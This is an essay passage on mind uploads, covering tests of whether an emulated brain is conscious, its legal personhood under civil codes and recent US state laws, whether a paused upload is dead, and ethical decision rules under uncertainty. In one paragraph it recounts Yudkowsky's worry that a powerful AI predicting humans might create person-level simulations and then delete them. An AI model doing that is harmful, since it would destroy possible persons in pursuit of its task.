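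They don't think introspection is that simple, but any process that relies on signals from the replaced tissue would have the same weakness. The test therefore has what they call an audience problem, because people who already trust silicon brains don't need it, and people who distrust them should also distrust a volunteer whose brain is half silicon. The AI Consciousness Test has the same problem. Bishop (2018), in *Is Anyone Home?*, calls that test "purely behavioral" and says he is skeptical of computed consciousness in general, so he is someone it would have to persuade.

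Let q be the chance that a volunteer whose experience had faded would notice and say so. If the examiner starts with a credence of 0.5 that the right organization is sufficient, and a working chip never causes a false report of loss, then a pass raises her credence to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − q))

| Chance of noticing a loss (q) | Credence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

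Udell and Schwitzgebel in effect argue that a skeptic should put q close to 0. Schneider has some reason to put it higher. She expects chips to differ from neurons in their fine details, so a loss of experience might come with a difference that the volunteer could detect. But if he reports a loss, engineers will try to improve the chip until he stops reporting it, and nobody will know whether they have restored his experience or only changed his reports.

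She could also say that most of his brain is still alive after the first operation, so his introspection should still work. This is plausible for the first chip if the introspective circuits are elsewhere, but it becomes less plausible with each replacement. Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that people can find it easier to fall into an error gradually than all at once.

*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) considers a skeptic who grants that a chip can do all the information processing that living tissue does, but insists that experience disappears anyway. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support him, because the patient's reports and behavior would be the same whether or not experience disappeared. They accept that the skeptic could be right, but consider his claim scientifically inert.

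A skeptic could instead claim that living tissue processes information in a way that no chip can match. Klatzmann and Doerig regard this as testable if the skeptic specifies the capacity and how it affects conscious processing. The chip test would then be useful, because the chips should keep failing if the skeptic is right. If they worked, the skeptic would be wrong about what chips can do.

This is a good answer in a dispute about scientific method, but it doesn't help the examiner much, because she has to decide what to believe about the woman's upload, and an untestable possibility can still be true. Udell and Schwitzgebel see a more modest use for the chip test, which is to check that the replacement parts work like the originals at an intermediate scale. A series of successful replacements could reassure someone whose only doubts are about that.

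### Joining a living hemisphere to an artificial one

Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, wants to replace half the brain at once. His idea comes from patients who had surgery for severe epilepsy that cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibers connecting the two hemispheres. Each hemisphere processes the opposite half of the visual field, and the left one usually controls speech.

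Closer to Truth's *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* describes one of Roger Sperry's experiments with these patients. The word "key" appeared on the patient's left and "ring" on her right for a tenth of a second, too briefly for her to move her eyes. When the experimenter asked what she saw, she said "ring". On the traditional account, such a patient can report what appeared on the left only with her left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. Sperry took results like this as evidence of two separate streams of consciousness.

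Watanabe infers that each hemisphere can produce visual experience on its own and that neither controls the other, an arrangement he calls "master-master". If so, an artificial hemisphere could replace a living one.

1. Engineers build a large network of spiking neurons, using connectomes for its initial wiring, and train it to see.
2. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles and insert a thin sheet with electrodes on both sides. According to Watanabe's page at the University of Tokyo, a coating of living tissue would encourage the cut fibers to grow onto it.
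3. The device takes over from one hemisphere and receives that hemisphere's half of the visual field.
4. The volunteer says what she sees.

In OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), a lecture abstract, Watanabe says that if the two halves of her visual field appear as a unified whole, consciousness resides in the device and has joined hers. He doesn't specify what she would say if they don't. She might report that half of the scene is missing, or she might have something like blindsight on that side.

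Watanabe's link would carry only the kind of signals that one hemisphere normally sends the other. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, argues that detailed experience of the device's half of the scene could then arise only if the device had a stream of consciousness. An ordinary visual implant can't test a device in this way, because it sends signals to living visual cortex, which may produce the experience itself.

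A serious problem with this is that the volunteer's report would not show that the experience is in the device. Suppose the device has replaced her right hemisphere and is shown a red cup, then a green one. If the signals that cross the link are the same for both cups, her living left hemisphere, which does the talking, has no way of knowing when to say "green". If the signals differ, the living hemisphere might have used them to produce the experience of green on its own.

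Watanabe recognizes the difficulty. He says there should be cases in which someone can tell two objects apart by experience even though the signals across the link don't distinguish them, and admits this would violate the laws of physics as we know them. He thinks intact brains probably do it anyway, through chaotic fluctuations that spread across both hemispheres. This is a large assumption to make before the experiment, and a skeptic about uploads will probably find it at least as hard to believe as the idea that a computer could be conscious.

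The split-brain evidence is also disputed. According to Discover Magazine, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients and concluded that there was no evidence of a split consciousness. The patients could report stimuli on either side in words or with either hand, although they couldn't compare a stimulus on one side with one on the other. If a single consciousness can survive the cut, a unified report wouldn't show that each side produces its own experience.

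Watanabe also proposes a simpler version with laboratory animals. Experimenters would cut the connections between two living hemispheres and replace them with an artificial link that could filter out the fluctuations. The animal would have to match objects on its left with objects on its right. If it succeeded with the full link and failed with the filtered one, he would count that as strong support for his hypothesis. The experiment would be a useful trial of the link, but success wouldn't show that a machine could be conscious, because both hemispheres would be alive. Failure with the filter might only mean that the fluctuations carried useful information.

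### What existing implants have done

Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* stresses that Watanabe's work is still theoretical. Nobody has carried out a chip test either. Prostheses already in use mostly send signals into living tissue or read signals from it. A cochlear implant, for example, stimulates the auditory nerve, and the living brain processes the resulting signals.

Implants in the visual cortex come somewhat closer to what Schneider has in mind. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported on a blind woman with 96 electrodes in her visual cortex. Stimulation made her see points of light, and she could recognize some letters. Klatzmann and Doerig discuss a case of this kind and note that researchers know the patient had an experience only because she said so. Even someone who thinks experience depends on biology alone can believe that the woman saw the lights and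 didn't merely report them, because the electrodes were only stimulating her living visual cortex.

The closest experiment to a replacement chip was done in a rat. In *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System* (2014), Ivan Herreros and colleagues connected an anesthetized rat's brain to a computer model of a circuit in the cerebellum that learns to time a blink. The anesthetic had switched off the rat's own circuit, but with the model connected, the rat learned to blink at a signal and later unlearned the response. The model took over the function of living tissue, but the rat was unconscious, and people remain conscious without a cerebellum.

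Nobody has yet replaced a region of human cortex with a device that performs the same function and then asked the patient what changed. The hardware also falls far short of what Watanabe needs, because 96 electrodes would reach only about one in every two million fibers in a corpus callosum.

### What each adds to a virtual EEG

A virtual EEG can show that the emulated brain is in a wake-like state. The other kinds of evidence are relevant to different questions, and the dead woman's examiner can't collect all of them.

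| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves open | Can she use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the donor | Whether the upload has this woman's abilities, weaknesses and memories | Whether an accurate copy has experiences | Yes, if somebody tested the donor in life |
| The upload's own reports | What it remembers and wants, and how it describes its own states | Whether it feels what it describes | Yes, if it can communicate |
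| A chip or artificial hemisphere | Reports from someone who still has a partly living brain | Whether those reports would change if experience faded | Only indirectly, through tests on living volunteers |

The tests in the first two rows are more useful for deciding whether the upload meets Locke's definition, once someone has granted that it is conscious. Only the test in the last row might change the examiner's credence in functionalism, and the size of the change depends on q.

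For results from volunteers to apply to her upload, the hardware would also have to be similar enough. If the volunteers' chips had a separate circuit for each neuron and her upload ran on an ordinary processor, a supporter of IIT could accept every successful chip test and still deny that the upload is conscious. A better experiment would connect a volunteer's brain to a patch of emulated cortex running on the same kind of computer as the upload. That computer would have to run the emulation in real time, and the Fudan simulation was far too slow.

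## Deciding an upload's status in law and under uncertainty

Suppose the woman's upload matches her old test scores, remembers where she buried the tin, and asks the laboratory not to switch it off. Most of the examiner's evidence won't help the laboratory's lawyer work out whether the upload is a legal person, because courts don't use brain recordings to decide whether a living adult is a person.

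### How the law identifies a natural person

Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from juridical persons such as companies. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, writes that the law recognizes natural persons because of the simple fact that they are human. The legal theorist Visa Kurki describes the typical case more fully. As Kanpai, Prabhananda and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Arnim Zola's Mind Upload into a Computer*, report, he lists four conditions:

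- she is a human being
- she has been born
- she is currently alive
- she is sentient

Civil codes tend to mention only some of these. In Germany, legal capacity begins when birth is complete. In Thailand, personality begins with birth as a living child and ends with death.

A woman who opens a bank account may have to show a passport, but she doesn't need an EEG or a brain scan. Judges consider brain evidence for narrower purposes, such as deciding whether someone has died or can manage their own affairs. If they can't, a court may appoint a guardian, but they are still a legal person. The law protected the Florida baby with anencephaly even though a task force had described such babies as permanently unconscious. Kurki describes a typical person as sentient, but courts don't test for sentience.

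The upload does not easily meet the other three conditions. It has no cells, so it isn't human in the biological sense. Its lawyer could reply that courts have never had to separate a human body from a human mind, because the two have always come together. This is a reasonable argument, but to accept it, a judge would have to extend the word "human" to a case that the code's drafters never considered.

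The upload was not born, but its donor was, so it could meet the requirement of birth by being the same person as her. None of the neural tests can establish that, and if the laboratory ran two copies, both could rely on her birth certificate. Lawmakers sometimes relax the requirement. The Thai code allows an unborn child rights if it is later born alive, and *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people.

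Being the same person as the donor would create a new problem, because the donor has a death certificate. Under the American death statute, the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing is enough to make someone legally dead. A functionalist might say that the donor's brain functions have resumed in the computer, but not that her heart has started beating again. If the upload claims to be a new being instead, a court would probably find that it isn't alive in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't grow or metabolize.

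Virtual PCI and the command test are relevant only to sentience. Even perfect results would not reduce the doubt about whether the upload is human, has been born and is alive.

Kanpai and six other law students reach a similar conclusion in their article on Arnim Zola, a scientist in a Marvel film who copies his mind into a computer before he dies. They say the copy would not have the original's rights under current law, but they see nothing in legal theory that makes this permanent. Otto von Gierke held that associations such as companies are real entities with their own role in society, and an upload might qualify in the same way. Hans Kelsen held that a being has rights if valid legal rules assign them to it, whether or not it is conscious. His account fits how the law already treats companies.

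### Muzyka's three options

Muzyka (2013), in *The Right to be Uploaded*, considers three ways for the law to treat an upload.

The law could treat an upload as property, which its owner could copy, edit, rewind or erase. A milder version would treat it like human remains, which nobody may deface. Muzyka imagines a family keeping an upload as a sort of interactive urn and switching it on for birthdays and anniversaries, which he thinks could drive anyone insane. A court could choose either version without any evidence about consciousness, but both could be horrific if the upload is conscious.

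The law could instead give the upload some protection without making it a person. Muzyka compares this with the treatment of livestock. The owner could dispose of the upload only in ways the law allowed, and harmful alterations would be illegal. This would suit an emulated mouse, for which good evidence of consciousness would support only moral status. It would be a strange compromise for the woman's upload, because a court that accepted that it could suffer would also have to explain why a being with her memories and powers of reasoning should have the same legal status as livestock.

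Muzyka's remaining option is to treat the upload as a human person, which he supports by analogy with a prosthesis. Someone with an artificial arm is still human, and the arm is legally part of her. If surgeons replace part of her brain after an injury, she is still human. Muzyka concludes that a computer running an upload is a prosthetic brain with a human being in it, who needs an artificial body to move around.

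The prosthesis analogy is strongest when surgeons gradually replace a living patient's brain. At every stage, the patient was a person the day before, and withdrawing that status would require a legal reason. The analogy is weaker for the dead woman. An artificial arm has an obvious owner, but in her case only the prosthesis remains, so calling it *her* prosthetic brain assumes that she is still there to use it.

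Full recognition would also affect the woman's family. If the upload is the same person as the donor, she never left an estate, and her heirs might have to return the house. Muzyka considers several rules for an upload that exists while its original is still alive:

- The laboratory keeps the upload paused until the original dies.
- The original acts as the upload's guardian for three to five years, after which it becomes a separate adult.
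- The law treats the upload at once as the original's adult descendant, with the same surname, its own responsibilities and no claim to the original's property.

He notices a flaw in the guardianship rule, which might make an upload of a five-year-old a legal adult when the original was only ten. The descendant rule would work best for the dead woman's upload, because a court could recognize it as a person without deciding whether it was her, and her heirs could keep the house.

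### Whether the law could create a new kind of person

A legislature doesn't have to classify the upload as a natural person. Chesterman says that most legal systems could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He separates two reasons for making something a legal person, convenience (as with companies) and moral worth. On convenience, he worries that developers would use artificial persons to avoid liability, because a "person" that owns nothing can't pay for the harm it causes. To grant personality for moral worth, he would want a machine that demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain why it acts as it does.

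An upload could probably satisfy Chesterman's last requirement in conversation, and its behavior could provide some evidence that it met the second. A skeptic would still dispute that it met the first. Chesterman thinks the law shouldn't permanently exclude machines that might one day meet his standard, although he doesn't say what demonstration would be enough.

Courts have given a different reason for refusing personhood to animals. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, describes how lawyers asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, citing their self-awareness, planning and sense of morality. An appeals court refused because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Ehrett, who opposes personhood for AI, thinks such cases could help courts give priority to embodied human beings. But the court's reason applies poorly to an accurate upload,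 which could sign a contract and understand that it had broken it. Chesterman also notes critics' objection that babies and comatose patients are persons despite having no duties.

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that human-like rights require the kind of consciousness that can ground personhood. They think the architecture of current artificial neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. This argument is weaker against an upload, because an upload copies the organization of a brain, though a supporter of IIT would still object to the hardware. They also argue that even a conscious AI system could have a kind of consciousness that can't ground personhood, partly because today's leading systems resemble swarms. The same problem would arise if a laboratory ran a thousand brief copies of the woman and merged their work, but not if it ran one upload continuously.

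Legal personhood also needn't be all or nothing. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, contrasts the orthodox theory, on which a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, with the bundle theory, on which personhood is a cluster of separate rights and liabilities. On the bundle theory, a legislature could protect the upload from deletion and let it sue through a guardian, but withhold the vote. One practical reason to withhold it is the fear, which Liebman mentions, that companies or governments controlling billions of artificial voters could skew elections. Uploads raise the same concern because they would be as easy to copy as any other program.

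### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Legislators wrote these laws with animals, rivers and chatbots in mind, so whether they cover an upload depends on their exact wording.

| State | Key wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | "artificial intelligence" and "inanimate objects" shall not be "granted personhood" | In force since July 2022 |
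| Utah | Government bodies may not grant or "recognize" legal personhood in "artificial intelligence" or "an inanimate object" | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" excludes "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" | Became law in April 2026 |
| Ohio (House Bill 469) | AI is "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and is not a person | Still in a House committee in mid-2026 |

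Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) doesn't define artificial intelligence or inanimate objects. A lawyer for the upload could argue that nobody designed its intelligence, since technicians copied it from a woman, and that the upload isn't asking the state to *grant* personhood, because it is already a person. A judge who looked up the debates would find little about copied minds. In Liebman's account, the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of an orangutan with rights and a robot brothel in Texas. Another supporter told the senate, "I love my tractor, I love my car, but they don't count." An upload might persuade a judge that it is more like a human than a tractor, but I doubt the judge would find Idaho's wording easy to get around.

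 Both the computer and its disks are inanimate objects on any ordinary reading.

Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) closes one of these gaps because it also bars courts from recognizing personhood that supposedly exists already. It defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but uses that definition only to exempt humans from a catch-all ban on personhood for "any other member of a taxonomic domain". The bans on AI and inanimate objects have no such exemption. An upload that convinced a Utah judge it was human could therefore still be denied personhood if the judge also classed it as AI, which the law doesn't define. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the whole law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

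Tennessee's wording is the clearest because an upload is a software program, whether or not it is also artificial intelligence. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, an earlier version defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens* and defined life partly by growth and reproduction. The senate replaced both definitions with the list of exclusions in April 2026, and FastDemocracy records that the bill became Public Chapter 781 that month. The law governs the word "person" in the state's code, so it wouldn't bind a federal court interpreting the same word in the US Constitution.

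Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further. Its definition of AI covers software that produces outputs by any "computational methods", which describes an upload exactly. The software need only be capable of simulating thinking, so the definition would cover an upload even if, as a functionalist might argue, the upload really thinks. Under the bill, AI systems would be nonsentient for all legal purposes and none could "be considered to possess consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings", so an Ohio judge would have to disregard even a perfect PCI score.

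Under the bill, the upload couldn't marry, own property or serve as a company director. Anything it earned would belong to whoever was responsible for running it, presumably the laboratory, which would also have to pay for any harm it caused. If surgeons replaced a living patient's neurons with chips one at a time, she would start as a natural person and end as a system that simulates human cognition, but the bill doesn't specify when her status would change.

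As of July 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings in October and November 2025 and none since. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, asked how he knew AI would never have inner experience, answered "imago dei", meaning that humans bear God's image. His answer is a bridging premise about who can be a person.

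The Regulatory Review counts at least nine states with such laws or bills, but its count includes North Dakota, where, according to Liebman, legislators removed the ban and enacted only a general definition of "person". It also lists Tennessee's bill as pending, although the bill had become law two months earlier. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2, but it went no further, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859* opens its definition of AI with the same words as Ohio's. A Kentucky legislator has requested a bill for 2027 that would state that software, hardware and machines are not human, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

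### Is a paused upload dead?

Suppose the laboratory runs short of money and pauses the upload after saving its complete state. The upload has no circulation to lose, so a court could apply only the brain part of the American death standard, and only by analogy. The pause stops every function of the emulated brain, but not irreversibly, because an operator could load the saved state and resume the emulation from the same point. By this standard the upload isn't dead, even if the pause lasts a century.

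The closest human case to a paused upload is a patient whose surgeons cool her to about 18°C and stop her circulation while they repair her aorta. Her EEG goes flat, but nobody declares her dead, because the surgeons expect to rewarm her. She can stay like that for well under an hour before the risk of brain damage climbs, whereas an upload's saved data can last as long as someone maintains the disks.

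Other ways of stopping an upload are harder to classify.

| What happens | Could function resume? | Dead, by analogy? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator pauses it and saves its state | Yes, from the same moment | No |
| The machine fails, and the last backup is a day old | Yes, without that day's memories | No, though the day is lost |
| Someone deletes the upload but keeps the original brain images | Only by building it again, without anything it learned after it first woke | Unclear |
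| Someone destroys the only key to an encrypted backup | Not by any practical method | Probably |
| Someone destroys every copy and every image | No | Yes |

One option in the 2023 draft revision of the American statute would have required only a *permanent* loss, rather than an irreversible one. In a hospital the distinction makes little practical difference, since the chance to revive a patient soon passes. A laboratory, however, could make its upload legally dead by deciding never to restart it, and could undo that legal death by reversing the decision.

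Because the statute applies to an "individual", a court would also have to decide whether two copies of an upload are one individual or two. If the copies have run separately for a year and the laboratory deletes one, a brain much like the deleted one is still working, but nobody can recover the deleted copy's memories from that year.

A pause can also harm an upload without killing it. An upload stored on a disk for thirty years might wake to find that most of its friends had died. If the upload were a legal person, a court might compare an unwanted pause with unlawful detention. In Tennessee it would have no such claim, because state law doesn't count it as a person.

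### When a test result should change the decision

Even where the law allows the laboratory to do as it likes, somebody has to decide what it should do. Let p be the probability that the upload is conscious, H the harm of wronging a conscious upload, and C the cost of protecting it. If the laboratory only wants to minimize expected harm, it should protect the upload when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

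When the examiner gave functionalism a 50% chance of being true, the earlier figures were about 0.48 after a pass and 0.04 after a fail. In this invented example, H is 100 units.

| Form of protection | C | Threshold, C / H | Passed (0.48) | Failed (0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the saved state | 1 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Run it for an hour a day | 20 | 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Run it all the time | 60 | 0.60 | No | No |

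The test changes the laboratory's decision only when the threshold falls between 0.04 and 0.48. Whatever the result, the laboratory should protect the upload if protection is cheap enough to put the threshold below this range, and shouldn't if protection is expensive enough to put the threshold above it.

Running an upload could take far more resources than storing it. If an upload has 100 trillion synapses and the program stores one 64-bit number for each, they take up 800 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen large hard drives. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, running the upload for one year of experience would occupy 14,000 graphics processors for 120 years. If the upload felt nothing, that computing power and electricity would be wasted when living people could have used them.

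Experts disagree about p. In a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, *Futures with Digital Minds*, 67 specialists gave a median probability of 90% that computers could in principle have experiences, but only 20% that such a computer would exist by 2030. They disagreed about whether the lives of such minds would be good or bad overall.

### Sandberg, Birch and Yudkowsky

Three writers have proposed rules that don't require an exact value of p.

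Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, proposed the "principle of assuming the most" in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014). Under this principle, researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse should get the care a laboratory owes a real mouse, so existing rules on animal experiments could largely apply to it. By the same reasoning, the woman's upload should get the treatment she would have been entitled to.

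Under Sandberg's rule, the examiner would use neural evidence to show that the program was a working emulation of this woman and not a replay or a crude model. She wouldn't use it to prove that the upload was conscious, and a low PCI wouldn't cancel the upload's protection, just as it wouldn't cancel a sleeping patient's. The rule allows for protecting many programs that can't suffer in order to avoid mistreating one that can.

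The main objection to the rule is how much protection it could require. If technicians build 500 faulty versions before one works, they may have 500 patients to look after, and every trial run becomes an experiment on a human subject. A large laboratory could afford to store them all, which would take about 400,000 terabytes by the estimate above, but it could not afford to give each one a decent life. The rule is also hard to apply to partial copies. A model with 67 populations of neurons is based on a human brain, but it would be absurd to give it a person's rights.

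Jonathan Birch's approach in *The Edge of Sentience* allows for degrees of protection. He calls something a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it can feel and enough is known about it to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. Citizens' panels, informed by experts, would then judge which precautions are proportionate. For AI, he adds that regulation should anticipate where the technology could credibly go as well as address what it can do now. A government following his advice would set rules for human emulations before anyone had made one.

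Neural evidence could be more useful under Birch's rule than under Sandberg's. An intact virtual brainstem and a wake-like EEG would help make an upload a sentience candidate, and the panel could use activity in the simulated pain pathways to identify what to guard against. The panel wouldn't have to settle whether functionalism is true. It would protect some systems that feel nothing, and it could also decide that a real but small risk of suffering didn't justify an expensive precaution.

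One objection is that a panel may be no better than a legislature at judging unfamiliar minds. Idaho also regulated ahead of the technology, after all, though in the opposite direction. Birch's process at least expects the rules to change with the evidence. The Regulatory Review suggests something similar for the state laws. They could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed them, or go back for review if a body such as the National Academies reported a major change in the science. It cites Britain, which set up a committee to advise on animal sentience. (The British law does name the groups of animals it covers, but ministers can add more.)

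Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, feared in his 2008 post *Nonperson Predicates* that a powerful AI trying to predict human behavior might simulate people in such detail that the simulations were themselves people, then delete them when it had its answer. He wanted a test that could certify some computations as definitely not persons. The test must never certify a person as a nonperson, no matter how many harmless programs it leaves uncertified.

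PCI would be useless for this, because anyone in dreamless sleep would fail it. Anatomy is more promising. A weather model or a simulation of a single neuron could get a certificate if it has nothing that could support memory or reasoning. So could Bensaid and colleagues' model, if everyone agreed that a person needs more than 1,060 equations. An accurate upload of the woman could never get one, so the rule would prevent the laboratory from dismissing the upload too early but wouldn't settle how to treat it.

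Applied to particular cases, the rules give different answers.

| System | Sandberg | Birch | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate emulation of a mouse | Treat it like a mouse | Probably a candidate, so consider precautions against pain | Could be certified, if "person" means a being with reason and self-awareness |
| The woman's upload, which passed the tests | Treat it like the woman | A candidate | Not certified |
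| The same upload after a low PCI | Treat it like the woman while she is unconscious | Still a candidate if it might wake | Not certified |

A nonperson certificate would establish that deleting the emulated mouse didn't kill a person, but a laboratory might treat it as permission to do anything to the mouse, which could still be in pain. Yudkowsky's rule also requires someone to prove that no person will ever receive a certificate. That proof needs at least a partial theory of which computations are persons, and functionalists and skeptics would both have to agree on it, even though a skeptic would certify every upload as a nonperson.
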